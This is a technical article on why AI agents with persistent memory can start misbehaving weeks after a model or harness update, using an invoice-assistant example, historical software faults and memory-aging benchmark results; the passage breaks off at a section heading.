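# Delayed-onset behavioral changes after model updates in long-running AI deployments

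## What a deployed agent consists of and what an update changes

A delayed-onset behavioral change is a change in an AI system's behavior that begins some time after an update. The system passes its tests on the day of the update and works properly for days or weeks before it starts to go wrong. A fault that begins immediately but that people notice late does not count. The problem mostly concerns AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and especially agents that work for months and carry information from one day to the next. A "model update" here means any change to the weights, software, prompts, settings or machines, whether by the operator, who runs the agent, or by a provider, who supplies the model or the software around it.

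### The parts, in one example

*Staying on Task* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, describes an accounts-payable agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders. For each line, the agent finds the vendor's terms, computes an adjustment and updates the ledger, and no one can tell from a wrong final ledger which step failed. In a smaller, imaginary case, a kitchen-equipment wholesaler starts using an invoice assistant in January. Every morning the assistant opens the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order, applies the supplier's terms, posts an entry in the ledger and sends anything odd to the bookkeeper. In the first week, the bookkeeper mentions that one supplier, Marlow Steel, gives 2% off for payment within ten days, and the assistant makes a note of it. By June it has handled about 4,000 invoices.

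The *weights* are the billions of numbers that training produced. They hold what the model learned about English, arithmetic and bookkeeping. By itself the model only turns text into text, so it cannot open a mailbox or retain anything from yesterday. Any information it needs about today's Marlow invoice must be in the *context window*, the text that the model can read in a single call. Letta, a company that builds agent-memory software, put the limit for leading models in late 2025 at 200,000 to 1 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Models recall what is in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows, according to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

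The *harness* is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model, as defined in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), which uses the equation "Agent = Model + Harness". In the invoice assistant, the harness runs a loop. It combines the standing instructions, some notes and the new invoice, and sends them to the model. The model replies with a request to look up a purchase order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and the loop repeats until the entry is in the ledger. The lookup and the posting are *tools*, actions the agent can take. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a model without such a loop is not an agent, and reviews evidence that changing the harness changes what a fixed model can do. Developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, which is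 why *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls the harness "not a neutral wrapper" but part of the agent's effective behavior.

Marlow's discount is recorded in the *memory store*, the text or data that an agent keeps between sessions and reads again later. A store can be as simple as the one in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated shop and each agent creates, revises and deletes its own list of at most 20 notes, each with a title and content. *Retrieval* is the step that selects which stored items enter the context window. Some harnesses search the store beforehand for text that resembles the task, while others give the model file names or saved queries and let it look things up as it works. If retrieval misses the Marlow note, the wholesaler loses the 2% discount, just as it would if nobody had written the note.

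When a long session nears the limit of the context window, the harness has the model summarize the conversation and then continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, and the agent also keeps the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Anthropic's later post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, which is to keep a complete log of the session outside the window. The agent can recover what the summary left out if it checks the log.

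Everything else is the *environment*: the suppliers and their invoice layouts, the purchase orders, the ledger, the bookkeeper, and the systems that the tools connect to.

### Behavior at a given time

Several authors have written down parts of the relation between these pieces. Letta describes an agent as a pair, weights and context. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, let the choice of action depend on the current observation and on the memory at time t. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call an agent "always-on" if what it does at a given moment depends on information it has kept from earlier, and not only on the prompt or task in front of it. With the harness as a term of its own, the relation becomes

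B(t) = f(W, H, M(t), E(t))

where W stands for the weights, H for the harness with its prompts and settings, M(t) for the memory store at time t and E(t) for the environment at time t. B(t) is a set of probabilities over possible actions, because models normally choose their words partly at random. The machines that run the model do not appear among the arguments. They carry out the computation, so a change in them is a change in f.

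Only M and E carry a t. W and H stay put until somebody replaces them, while the memory and the environment move every day without any release. For the memory, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, give the rule of motion. In the letters of the formula above, with D(t) for the dialogue of the session at time t, it is

M(t+1) = U(M(t), D(t); W, H)

The new store is a function U of the old store and the latest session, and the model and its prompts help determine what U does. The environment can change independently of the agent (Marlow may end its discount). It also changes because the agent acts on it, so an entry that the assistant posts in March is part of what it reads in April.

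The second equation shows how an update can cause late faults. Suppose the wholesaler replaces the weights W with W′ on day k. f(W′, H, M(k), E(k)) handles the next invoice, so the new model is reading notes that the old model wrote. Any difference in behavior that day comes from how the new model reads and reasons. But W′ is now also part of U, so the new model writes the notes from day k onward. If it tends to shorten notes, it may later change the Marlow entry from "2% off if paid within ten days" to "offers discount". This would affect behavior only at the next Marlow invoice after the rewrite, and no test on the day of the update could have found the problem in the store, because the entry had not yet been changed.

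The effects of W and H also cannot be estimated separately and then added, because they interact. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so its engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early in the same harness, so the resets were no longer needed.

### Kinds of update, and who can see them

*Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) divides the places where an agent can change into model, harness and context. A finer division is useful for updates, because not everyone can see the same ones. Suppose the wholesaler buys its harness from a software vendor, and the harness calls a model on a model provider's servers.

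| Update | Term that changes | In the invoice example | Who can see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | W | The provider's next model takes over the invoices | The provider; the vendor and the wholesaler if they fix the version |
| New prompt | H | An added instruction asks for shorter replies | Whoever wrote the prompt |
| New default setting | H | The model reasons less before each posting | The vendor; users if the vendor announces it |
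| New memory code | H, and through it M | Notes older than 90 days leave the store | The vendor |
| New serving hardware or software | f | Requests go to another type of chip | The provider |

The bookkeeper, who is the person most likely to notice a wrong payment, has direct sight of almost none of this.

New weights are the easiest kind of update to track, at least where the provider ties them to a fixed name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind a model ID stay constant and that a new version ships under a new ID. An alias, however, is a convenience name that points to the most recent snapshot of a model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. An operator who had used an alias in a configuration file could therefore receive new weights without doing anything.

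Outsiders can check such promises only indirectly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) run by ten providers. They recorded each model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, and flagged a change when these moved far outside the endpoint's usual fluctuation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, a little under one per endpoint per year, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to be the most stable. The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. Two declined to give details and two did not answer. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software, though either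 can affect a customer's results. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extends such monitoring to endpoints that do not return probabilities, and notes that providers often make changes without notice.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes real examples of the three middle rows, all from 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium and explained the change to users in a dialog inside the product. On March 26, it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of replies. All three changes made the product worse for some users without changing the model's weights.

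Serving changes are the hardest to see. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Anthropic now tells customers that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can all change while the model ID stays the same. In its documentation, the company gives an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently.

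The table leaves out changes that the agent itself makes to the memory store, because nobody ships them as updates. Some harnesses let the agent reorganize its notes between sessions, a feature that Letta calls "agent dreaming". People can inspect notes in plain language by reading them, which they can't do with weights. The bookkeeper could read the Marlow entry in a minute, but someone would have to think of checking it.

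### "The weights are frozen, so the behavior is frozen"

This argument is tempting, and people usually state only its first line and its last. In full it needs two more:

1. The weights do not change after deployment.
2. The same weights respond in the same way to the same input.
3. The agent receives the same input in June as in January.
4. Therefore the agent behaves in June as it did in January.

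Weights mostly stay fixed after deployment. Letta names one notable exception, the code-completion model in the editor Cursor, which kept learning from user feedback in production. The weights an agent uses can also change when a model alias switches to a new version, but an operator can largely prevent this by fixing the version.

The same input produces the same response only on average, because models pick their words partly at random and the underlying probabilities also fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a server processes requests in batches, that the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may run on different chips. Over two weeks, the probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the letter "x" fluctuated around a steady average. Such variation makes testing harder, but it is not drift. A new serving system can change the average itself,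 but that is an update that happens on a specific date. The premise therefore holds if "the same way" means "with the same probabilities".

The claim about the input is false, because the harness assembles the model's input from M(t) and E(t), and both have changed by June. An identical Marlow invoice arrives with an empty memory store in January and with five months of notes in June, some of them about other steel suppliers with different discounts. Better engineering would not remove this effect, because people give an agent memory so that its past will alter its behavior. According to Letta, two instances of one model with different contexts can behave as entirely different agents, and the same applies to one instance at two dates.

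The argument does support a weaker conclusion. If W, H and the serving machinery are fixed, the rule that leads from memory and environment to behavior is also fixed, though the behavior can still change. Someone who restores the June store and the June environment should therefore get the June behavior back, with the same run-to-run variation, and can study the fault. But the fixed rule gives no assurance about June to someone who tested it only in January.

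One could also freeze the memory by resetting the agent after every task. Nothing would then carry over to cause problems later, and Ding and colleagues grant that this makes the agent safe in a narrow sense. But the bookkeeper would have to explain the Marlow discount again every morning, and the suppliers would still change.

### What a test of a fresh agent measures

Before an update, a careful vendor runs the new version on a set of saved invoices, typically with an empty store or a few sample notes. That measures f(W′, H, M(0), E(test)), the agent's behavior at a single point in its deployment. The test is a good check of whether the new model can read an invoice and compute 2%, but it cannot reveal an error that arises only from what an earlier session left behind. Ding and colleagues observe that single-task benchmarks cannot detect this class of failure. Zhu and colleagues criticize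 developers for evaluating long-lived agents "like freshly initialized models". Their own benchmark tests the same agent at ten points between its 8th and 50th sessions, and accuracy tends to fall over that period.

The Claude Code change of March 26 had a bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was designed to discard earlier reasoning once in such a session, but the bug discarded it at every turn. A test that opens a new session, runs a task and closes it would never trigger the bug, however often it was repeated. The change passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic attributes this partly to the rarity of the condition and to two unrelated changes that made the bug harder to reproduce.

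In AccountingBench, an experiment with a year of a real software company's accounts, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first monthly close. Later the balances were more than 15% off, about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. A trial that ended after one month would have passed these models. The models date from mid-2025, so the size of the error is weak evidence about current ones.

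The wholesaler's vendor could do better by testing the new version on a copy of the live store. This would test f(W′, H, M(k), E(k)), the agent as it will be on the morning after the update, and would catch a new model that misreads old notes. The vendor still couldn't test the agent with the store as it will be a month later, M(k+30), because the new model has not yet written its share of it.

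## Late onset, late detection, and three ways a fault can arrive late

Suppose the wholesaler's vendor tests the new model on a copy of the live store, finds nothing wrong and installs it on March 2. On March 9 the model tidies its notes and shortens the Marlow entry to "offers discount". The next Marlow invoice comes on March 20, and the assistant pays it in full. The bookkeeper notices the missing 2% discount on April 10 and tells the vendor. On April 17 the vendor's engineers trace the error to the shortened note.

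Any late failure has four dates: the change (March 2 in this example), the first wrong behavior (March 20), the first report (April 10) and the confirmed cause (April 17). The *onset delay* is the time between the change and the first wrong behavior it causes, here 18 days. The *detection delay* is the time from the first wrong behavior until the people responsible recognize it, here 21 days. Diagnosis takes another week. A report ends the detection delay only if it reaches someone who believes it and can act on it. If the vendor's help desk had closed the bookkeeper's ticket as a user error, the delay would have continued.

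On April 10, anyone investigating knows only that the update was 39 days ago. The gap would be just as long if the new model had mispaid a Marlow invoice on its first morning and nobody had checked. A better test before release could have caught that fault, but not a fault that began on March 20. To tell which kind of fault it is, someone must search the ledger for the first wrong payment, which is hard before knowing what the mistake looks like. The date of the first wrong behavior is therefore likely to be the last of the four dates anyone establishes.

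### Telling the kinds of fault apart

A *dormant fault* is present from the start but has no effect until a particular condition occurs. An *accumulating fault* has an effect that grows with running time or stored state until it matters. An *externally triggered fault* occurs when a change outside the system makes its behavior wrong, even though that behavior hasn't changed since the update. For example, a payroll program that deducts tax at 20% is correct until the government raises the rate to 21%.

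In principle, an engineer can tell the three apart by giving the input that failed to a fresh copy of the updated system, in its release-day state. If the fault is dormant, the fresh copy fails too. If it is accumulating, the fresh copy succeeds because it lacks the state that built up. If the trigger was external, the fresh copy gives the same answer as the running system, but that answer would have been right on release day. The new model would pay the March 20 invoice correctly from the original Marlow note, so the wholesaler's fault is an accumulating one.

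### A dormant fault: Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google Cloud customer, reprints Google's report on an outage that affected services around the world. The failure was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within its quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks and released the new version region by region, a common precaution that limits the damage from a bad release.

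The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy change appeared in the data, and none appeared during the gradual rollout. Each region therefore ran the new version without executing the faulty lines. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with unintended blank fields was inserted at Google. The gradual rollout gave no protection because Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields and crashed everywhere.

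The onset delay was 14 days. Google's engineers were working on the incident within two minutes and had identified the cause within ten. The first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down Google's status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because they ran it on Google Cloud.

Google concludes that a feature flag, a switch for turning new code on gradually, would have exposed the problem in its staging environment. That follows only if the staging data also included a policy with blank fields. The fault occurred only when the new code processed such a policy, so a test with just one of the two would have passed whenever it was run.

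### An accumulating fault: the Patriot clock

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted tenths of a second since its last start, as a whole number. To predict a missile's position it had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each conversion lost a little. After 100 hours the count stood at 3.6 million and the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds short. The error per tenth of a second was therefore

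0.3433 s ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 s

At that rate a clock loses one second in about twelve days. But the computer used the time to calculate the *range gate*, the small area of sky where the radar should look for the missile next, and a Scud covers a long distance in a third of a second.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
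| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These GAO distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 meters per second, roughly a fifth more than the 3,750 mph GAO gives for a Scud. The Patriot loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half, which happens after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

Because the error grew steadily but the outcome changed abruptly, a test that recorded only hits and misses would have passed at both hour 1 and hour 8. Measuring the shift would have shown 55 meters at hour 8, and simple proportion would then have given the hour of failure. The Army could have done this with Israeli recordings it received on February 11, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Its engineers released corrected software on February 16, but they did not calculate how long a battery could safely run. On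 February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because they assumed nobody ran a Patriot for so many hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, one day after the attack. The Army had known of the fault for two weeks before the attack, so late detection was not the problem.

The case also has an external component. The Patriot was designed to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and to stay at one site for only a few hours. The shift is proportional to the target's speed, so with a gate of the same size, the system would have had to run for at least 50 hours before losing such an aircraft. Updates also hid the fault. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and each installation required a shutdown that reset the clock to zero, so every new version started when the error was smallest.

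### Software aging and the planned restart

Engineers call this kind of decline *software aging*, but the term has two meanings. *Software Aging*, a 1994 lecture by Parnas, begins with an imagined objection much like the argument about frozen weights, that a program is a mathematical product, so if it is correct today it will be correct in 100 years. Parnas replies that this is "true but not really relevant". A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want it. He says programs age because their owners fail to adapt them to changing needs, or because people who do not understand their design adapt them badly. He excludes the slowdown when a program fails to release memory, which he considers a separate and more curable problem.

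Reliability engineers use "aging" mainly for the problem that Parnas excluded, decline with running time, as with the Patriot clock. The standard remedy comes from *Software rejuvenation* (1995), by Huang, Kintala and colleagues at the telephone company AT&T. *Rejuvenation* means stopping a program in an orderly way, preferably when it has little to do, and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. For a long calculation, they restart from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) so that the work is not lost. They tried this on systems including one that collected billing data.

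A planned restart is worthwhile only if an old process is more likely to fail than a new one, the observation behind a patent on the technique, *Apparatus and methods for software rejuvenation*. This was true of the Patriot. A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds, so rebooting every eight hours would have limited the shift to 55 meters and taken about 0.3% of operating time. Restarting did not help in Google's outage, because Service Control's new processes read the same blank fields and crashed again. Even after Google had disabled the faulty code, so many processes restarted at once in one large region that they overloaded their shared database, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

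Software aging still occurs in recent programs. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) ran four applications written by language models under long workloads and found that memory use rose in all of them. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) concludes that passing functional tests does not show that such a program is fit to run for long periods.

### Restarting an agent that has a memory

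Rejuvenation works well for a billing server because the state it discards has no value. Some of an agent's accumulated state is clutter, but the rest is what makes the agent useful. Harnesses deal with this by restarting only the conversation. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), for example, the agent can call a tool that clears its whole history and returns only its working memory, which consists of saved entries, including facts it has marked as verified. This removes old tool output and abandoned reasoning, but any false "verified fact" remains after the reset.

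*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the risk of an agent's memory. The researchers let 13 copies of a coding agent explore a simulated island for 30 hours. The harness cleared each agent's conversation every hour but kept its memory files. The researchers then gave each agent four tasks and compared its results with those of agents whose memory was empty. On a task that involved carrying objects up to a high point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the fresh ones 3.5. The two groups scored about the same at building a single tall tower, but two experienced agents built lower towers than any fresh agent did.

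One weak builder had written in its notes that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. This was false, but hourly resets did not correct it because the agent reread the note after each one. When the researchers deleted every mention of the belief, the agent's towers became significantly taller. Deleting another agent's true note about how to produce extra blocks cut its output from six towers to two. These results show that neither resetting the conversation nor erasing all of an agent's notes is a good general fix. The researchers tested deletions on only three selected agents, with five runs per task, so the results do not establish how common harmful notes are. Agents can also correct themselves. One had recorded as fact that it could not place a rock, but later tried anyway and succeeded.

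Returning the memory store to an earlier version is a more exact counterpart to restarting from a checkpoint. *ChronoMem* (2026) does this in response to an ordinary request to undo something, and notes that existing memory benchmarks do not test it. The wholesaler would need a version from before March 9, when the model shortened the note. The version from March 19, the day before the first wrong payment, already contained the fault. Going back far enough would also remove more than five weeks of good notes. If the new model stays in place, it may shorten the Marlow entry again.

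### Borderline cases

A fault can appear late even when the behavior changed on the day of the update. Suppose the new model misreads one invoice in 2,000, at random, from its first day, and the assistant handles 30 invoices a day. The first error will come after 67 days on average, and a test on 200 saved invoices would miss the fault nine times out of ten. This is better described as an immediate change with a rare effect than as a long onset delay, because B(t), the agent's behavior at time t, is a set of probabilities, and the probability of an error rose on the day of the update and has stayed the same since. Planned restarts would not help, but a larger test would. About 6,000 invoices without an error would rule out a rate of one in 2,000 with 95% confidence. It takes several failures to distinguish this case from an accumulating fault, whose errors become more frequent with time.

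Whether a fault is classed as rare or dormant depends on what people know about it. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) recorded 78,933 runs of the small programs that maintained one coding agent's memory. Fourteen runs failed between July 8 and August 10 because of stray control characters in the text they were processing. To someone who only counted failures, these would look like random events at a low rate. Once Helwig knew about the characters, the failures could be traced to a dormant fault with a recurring trigger, which a test could reproduce at will. July 8 is only the date of the first recorded failure, since the memory system entered service on May 24 and detailed recording did not begin until July 2.

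A fault can also be present from the start but go unnoticed. Helwig had configured a backup model to take over part of the memory search if the main one failed. The backup produced lists of 768 numbers, but the index accepted only lists of 1,024, so it could never have worked. The only symptom was an extra delay of about 18 seconds, plus a timeout, whenever the main model was slow to start. The onset was immediate and only the detection was late if a working backup counts as part of the system's behavior, but if only the user's experience counts, the fault was dormant until the main model's first slow start. Anyone who reports an onset delay therefore has to say which behavior they mean.

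The same question arises for the machines that run language models. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six server configurations for 36 hours each and found a memory leak in every one, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. Response times and error rates barely changed. At the highest rate, a server would lose about 110 megabytes in a month, too little to trouble an operator. The fault accumulates from the first hours, but it has no onset date until it slows or breaks a reply.

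## How accumulated memory degrades an agent, and what a model swap does to it

A leak of that size never reaches the user, but an agent's memory store also gets worse with use, and this does lead to wrong answers for the user. The most detailed measurements come from AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. Its latest version tests ten memory systems with six GPT and Claude models in about 400 runs.

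### How the benchmark works

A program builds each test history, or *timeline*, by inserting short statements of fact into chosen sessions of ordinary conversation between a user and an assistant on a theme such as meal planning or software development. In session 1 of one timeline, the user mentions that their library membership number is 46912. Timelines in the main experiments have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, while others have 200 sessions and about 444,000. The memory system receives the sessions in order, with nothing to mark the inserted statements.

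At up to ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers freeze the memory and ask the same questions again. The program generated the history, so the right answer to each question is known, as are the tempting wrong ones, such as the library number of the user's uncle. This lets a fixed rule score the answers without a second model as judge. An answer is correct if it gives the expected name or number with at most two extra words. In a check of all answers from the main experiments, the rule had wrongly rejected 0.26% and wrongly accepted 0.04%. A strong model, gpt-6-sol, answered 99% of the questions correctly when given the whole history, so very few are unanswerable.

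The ten memory systems fall into three families. *Retrieval* systems store the conversations and search them when a question is asked. Naive RAG stores every exchange word for word, and HippoRAG 2 adds an index of the people and things mentioned. *In-context* memories are short enough to fit whole in the prompt, and a model revises them after every session. In Self-managed, the model adds, rewrites and deletes notes in a notebook. Summarize combines the old summary with the new session to make a new summary, while Consolidating keeps the latest session word for word and folds older ones into a summary. In *agentic* memories (A-Mem, MemoryOS, LightMem, SimpleMem and Mem0), a model turns the conversation into small items, which the harness searches later.

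### Four kinds of aging

*Compression aging* is the loss of facts when a model shortens what it stores. The model has to choose what to keep before the questions arrive. In session 4 of one timeline, the user says they are loyal to a cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence, and never mentions it again. The Summarize system, run with gpt-6-luna, still had a line about the brand at session 30, at word 1,164 of a 1,255-word summary. The system limits a summary to about 2% of the history's length, and if the model exceeds the limit twice, the harness cuts the surplus from the end. The line disappeared between sessions 30 and 35. Lam and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which repeated summaries gradually distort a fact, but they report no experiment.

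*Interference aging* happens when the right fact is still in memory but similar entries keep the agent from using it. On the project page of the benchmark's first version, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a team that sets a test coverage target of 85% and later reports reaching 87%. When asked for the target, the agent answers 87%. In the current benchmark, the agent must distinguish each of the user's values from twelve other people's, and a Naive RAG search returns only ten exchanges. With gpt-4o-mini, Naive RAG answered 95% of fact questions correctly at session 8 and 58% at session 50, though it had deleted nothing. It rarely replied that it did not know, and it increasingly gave another person's value. The researchers note that their prompt encourages such answers by demanding only a name or number.

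*Revision aging* occurs when a fact changes and the agent answers with an old version. In one 200-session timeline, the user changes coworking spaces repeatedly, until the history contains 40 versions of where they work. Naive RAG keeps every version, and all of them resemble the question. In tests that varied the number of versions, gpt-6-luna identified the current one 96% of the time with ten versions, 53% with 20, and 32% with 30. Accuracy starts to fall once there are more versions than a single search returns.

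A longer prompt does not solve every such problem. With the full history in its prompt, the same model still named the current version in 83% of cases after 30 changes. But when the researchers asked how many versions there had been, its accuracy fell from 92% with six versions to 6% with 30. They suggest keeping such values in an explicit, structured form and updating them at each change. The invoice assistant, for instance, would do better to keep a running count of Marlow's price rises than to recount them from five months of notes.

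*Maintenance aging* is the loss of knowledge caused by a change made to the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its notes or deleting old transcripts. The benchmark's first version, from May 2026, included a deletion test. According to AgingBench's *Reference & methodology*, when researchers deleted an agent's conversation history early in the run, its final recall was 0.083, compared with 0.250 for an undisturbed agent. The experiments in the latest version replace the model instead.

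### Losses by type of memory

Zhu and colleagues compute one loss for each kind of aging. The compression loss is the share of early facts missing from memory at session 50. The interference loss is the drop in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory. The revision loss is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one. Each cell below shows the loss first with gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and then with the newer gpt-6-luna. In each case, the same model maintains the memory and answers the questions.

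| Family | Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Naive RAG | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
| Retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.59 |
| In-context | Self-managed (notebook) | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.06 |
| In-context | Summarize | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.13 |
| In-context | Consolidating | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.04 |
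| Agentic | A-Mem | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Agentic | MemoryOS | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Agentic | LightMem | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.65 / 0.52 |
| Agentic | SimpleMem | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.09 |
| Agentic | Mem0 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.35 |

Memory stores that keep everything lose nothing to compression, but they often produce outdated answers. MemoryOS lost none of the early facts but gave outdated values for more than 80% of the facts that had changed. Consolidation with gpt-6-luna, by contrast, gave outdated answers for only 4% of changed facts but had lost 97% of the early facts by session 50. An operator worried about quoting old prices would therefore choose consolidation, while one worried about forgetting old promises would choose a store that keeps everything.

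The columns should not be added up. The last two make a memory that discards nearly everything look better than it is, because a changed fact that has disappeared does not count as outdated, and the interference loss covers only the facts that survive. The researchers chose the 2% limit on summary length, and a looser limit would presumably save more facts.

A better model helps only with the work that the model itself does. With the Self-managed notebook, the agent answered 19% of fact questions correctly at session 50 using gpt-4o-mini and 87% using gpt-6-luna, which writes much better notes. Naive RAG improved only from 58% to 62%, because a model cannot use a passage that the search did not return. gpt-6-luna scored highest, at 94%, with no memory system and the full history in its prompt. This is a reasonable choice for a short deployment, but the model must process the whole history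 for every question, and a long history eventually outgrows the context window.

### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer does not reveal whether the fact was never stored, was stored but not found, or was found and misused. Zhu and colleagues separate these by asking the same question under three conditions. Suppose that an agent gets the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

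| Condition | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Whatever the system's own search returns | 0.50 |
| Perfect retrieval | Every relevant item in the agent's own store | 0.70 |
| Perfect evidence | The original statements from the history | 0.95 |

Perfect retrieval raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, so the *read error* is 0.20. Replacing the agent's stored items with the original statements raises it to 0.95, so the *write error*, which comes from information the agent once had but did not store in usable form, is 0.25. The remaining 0.05 is the *use error*, where the model had everything it needed and still answered wrongly. In this case, improving what the agent stores would help somewhat more than improving retrieval, and improving how the model uses the information would help very little.

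In the perfect conditions, the model receives the competing statements along with the correct one, and nothing marks which is correct. When the whole memory goes into the prompt, there is no search to replace, so the researchers skip the middle condition and check whether the right value appears in the memory text.

Better search can fix a memory error only if the system has stored the facts it needs. In one test, a user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while an acquaintance's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. At session 50, the researchers asked seven memory systems which banking service the user's app works with, and six answered StarlingBank. Perfect retrieval corrected the answer for Naive RAG, LightMem and MemoryOS. Naive RAG's search had returned the statement "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without the preceding statement, which said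 what "it" was. Mem0, Summarize and Consolidating answered correctly only when given the original statements. Mem0's store contained the same sentence about StarlingBank, also without its context, and nothing that connected ZephyrBank with PennyTrack.

The wholesaler's assistant pays Marlow correctly when it works from the original note, but not when it works from the shortened one. The fault is therefore in how the shortened note was written, and a new search engine would not fix it.

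Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, divided the error in a similar way using different data, from two older open-weight models and 48 synthetic histories. About 80% of the error came from writing when the memory consisted of model-written notes, and 81% came from retrieval when it consisted of searchable transcript passages. The agreement is encouraging, although their retrieval system was deliberately basic and found the necessary passage only about 60% of the time.

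The use error is the least certain of the three quantities. With clean evidence, Zhu and colleagues found it to be 3% or less at session 50. When they mixed the same evidence into the material the model normally sees, it rose to 20% for Mem0 and 14% for Consolidating, but stayed at 2% for Naive RAG. They present the method as a way to identify which stage is worth repairing, and do not claim that it divides the causes exactly.

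### Test questions and real tasks

AgingBench mostly asks direct questions, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" Real users are more likely to say "Please draft an email to my current nutritionist" and leave the agent to work out that it needs a name. Rephrasing the questions as tasks like this lowered accuracy in every system tested. In retrieval systems, the loss came mainly from the search, because a vague request produces a vague query. In-context memories more often contained the name, but the model failed to use it when writing the email. Most of the failed drafts looked complete. Some had a placeholder or another person's name, and the agent asked the user in only a minority of cases. The table therefore probably understates the losses in everyday work.

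Other features of the benchmark may bias the results in the opposite direction. The sessions have simulated dates, but a whole timeline can run as fast as the models respond, and no supplier or ledger changes in the meantime, so a loss at session 50 can't be converted into a number of weeks. The 50-session timelines also contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones, and a real user with fewer lookalike facts would probably see a slower decline. Most of the models are small and cheap, well below the best available in late 2026. Zhu and colleagues name a comparison with records from real deployments as the main open task.

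### Replacing the model that writes the notes

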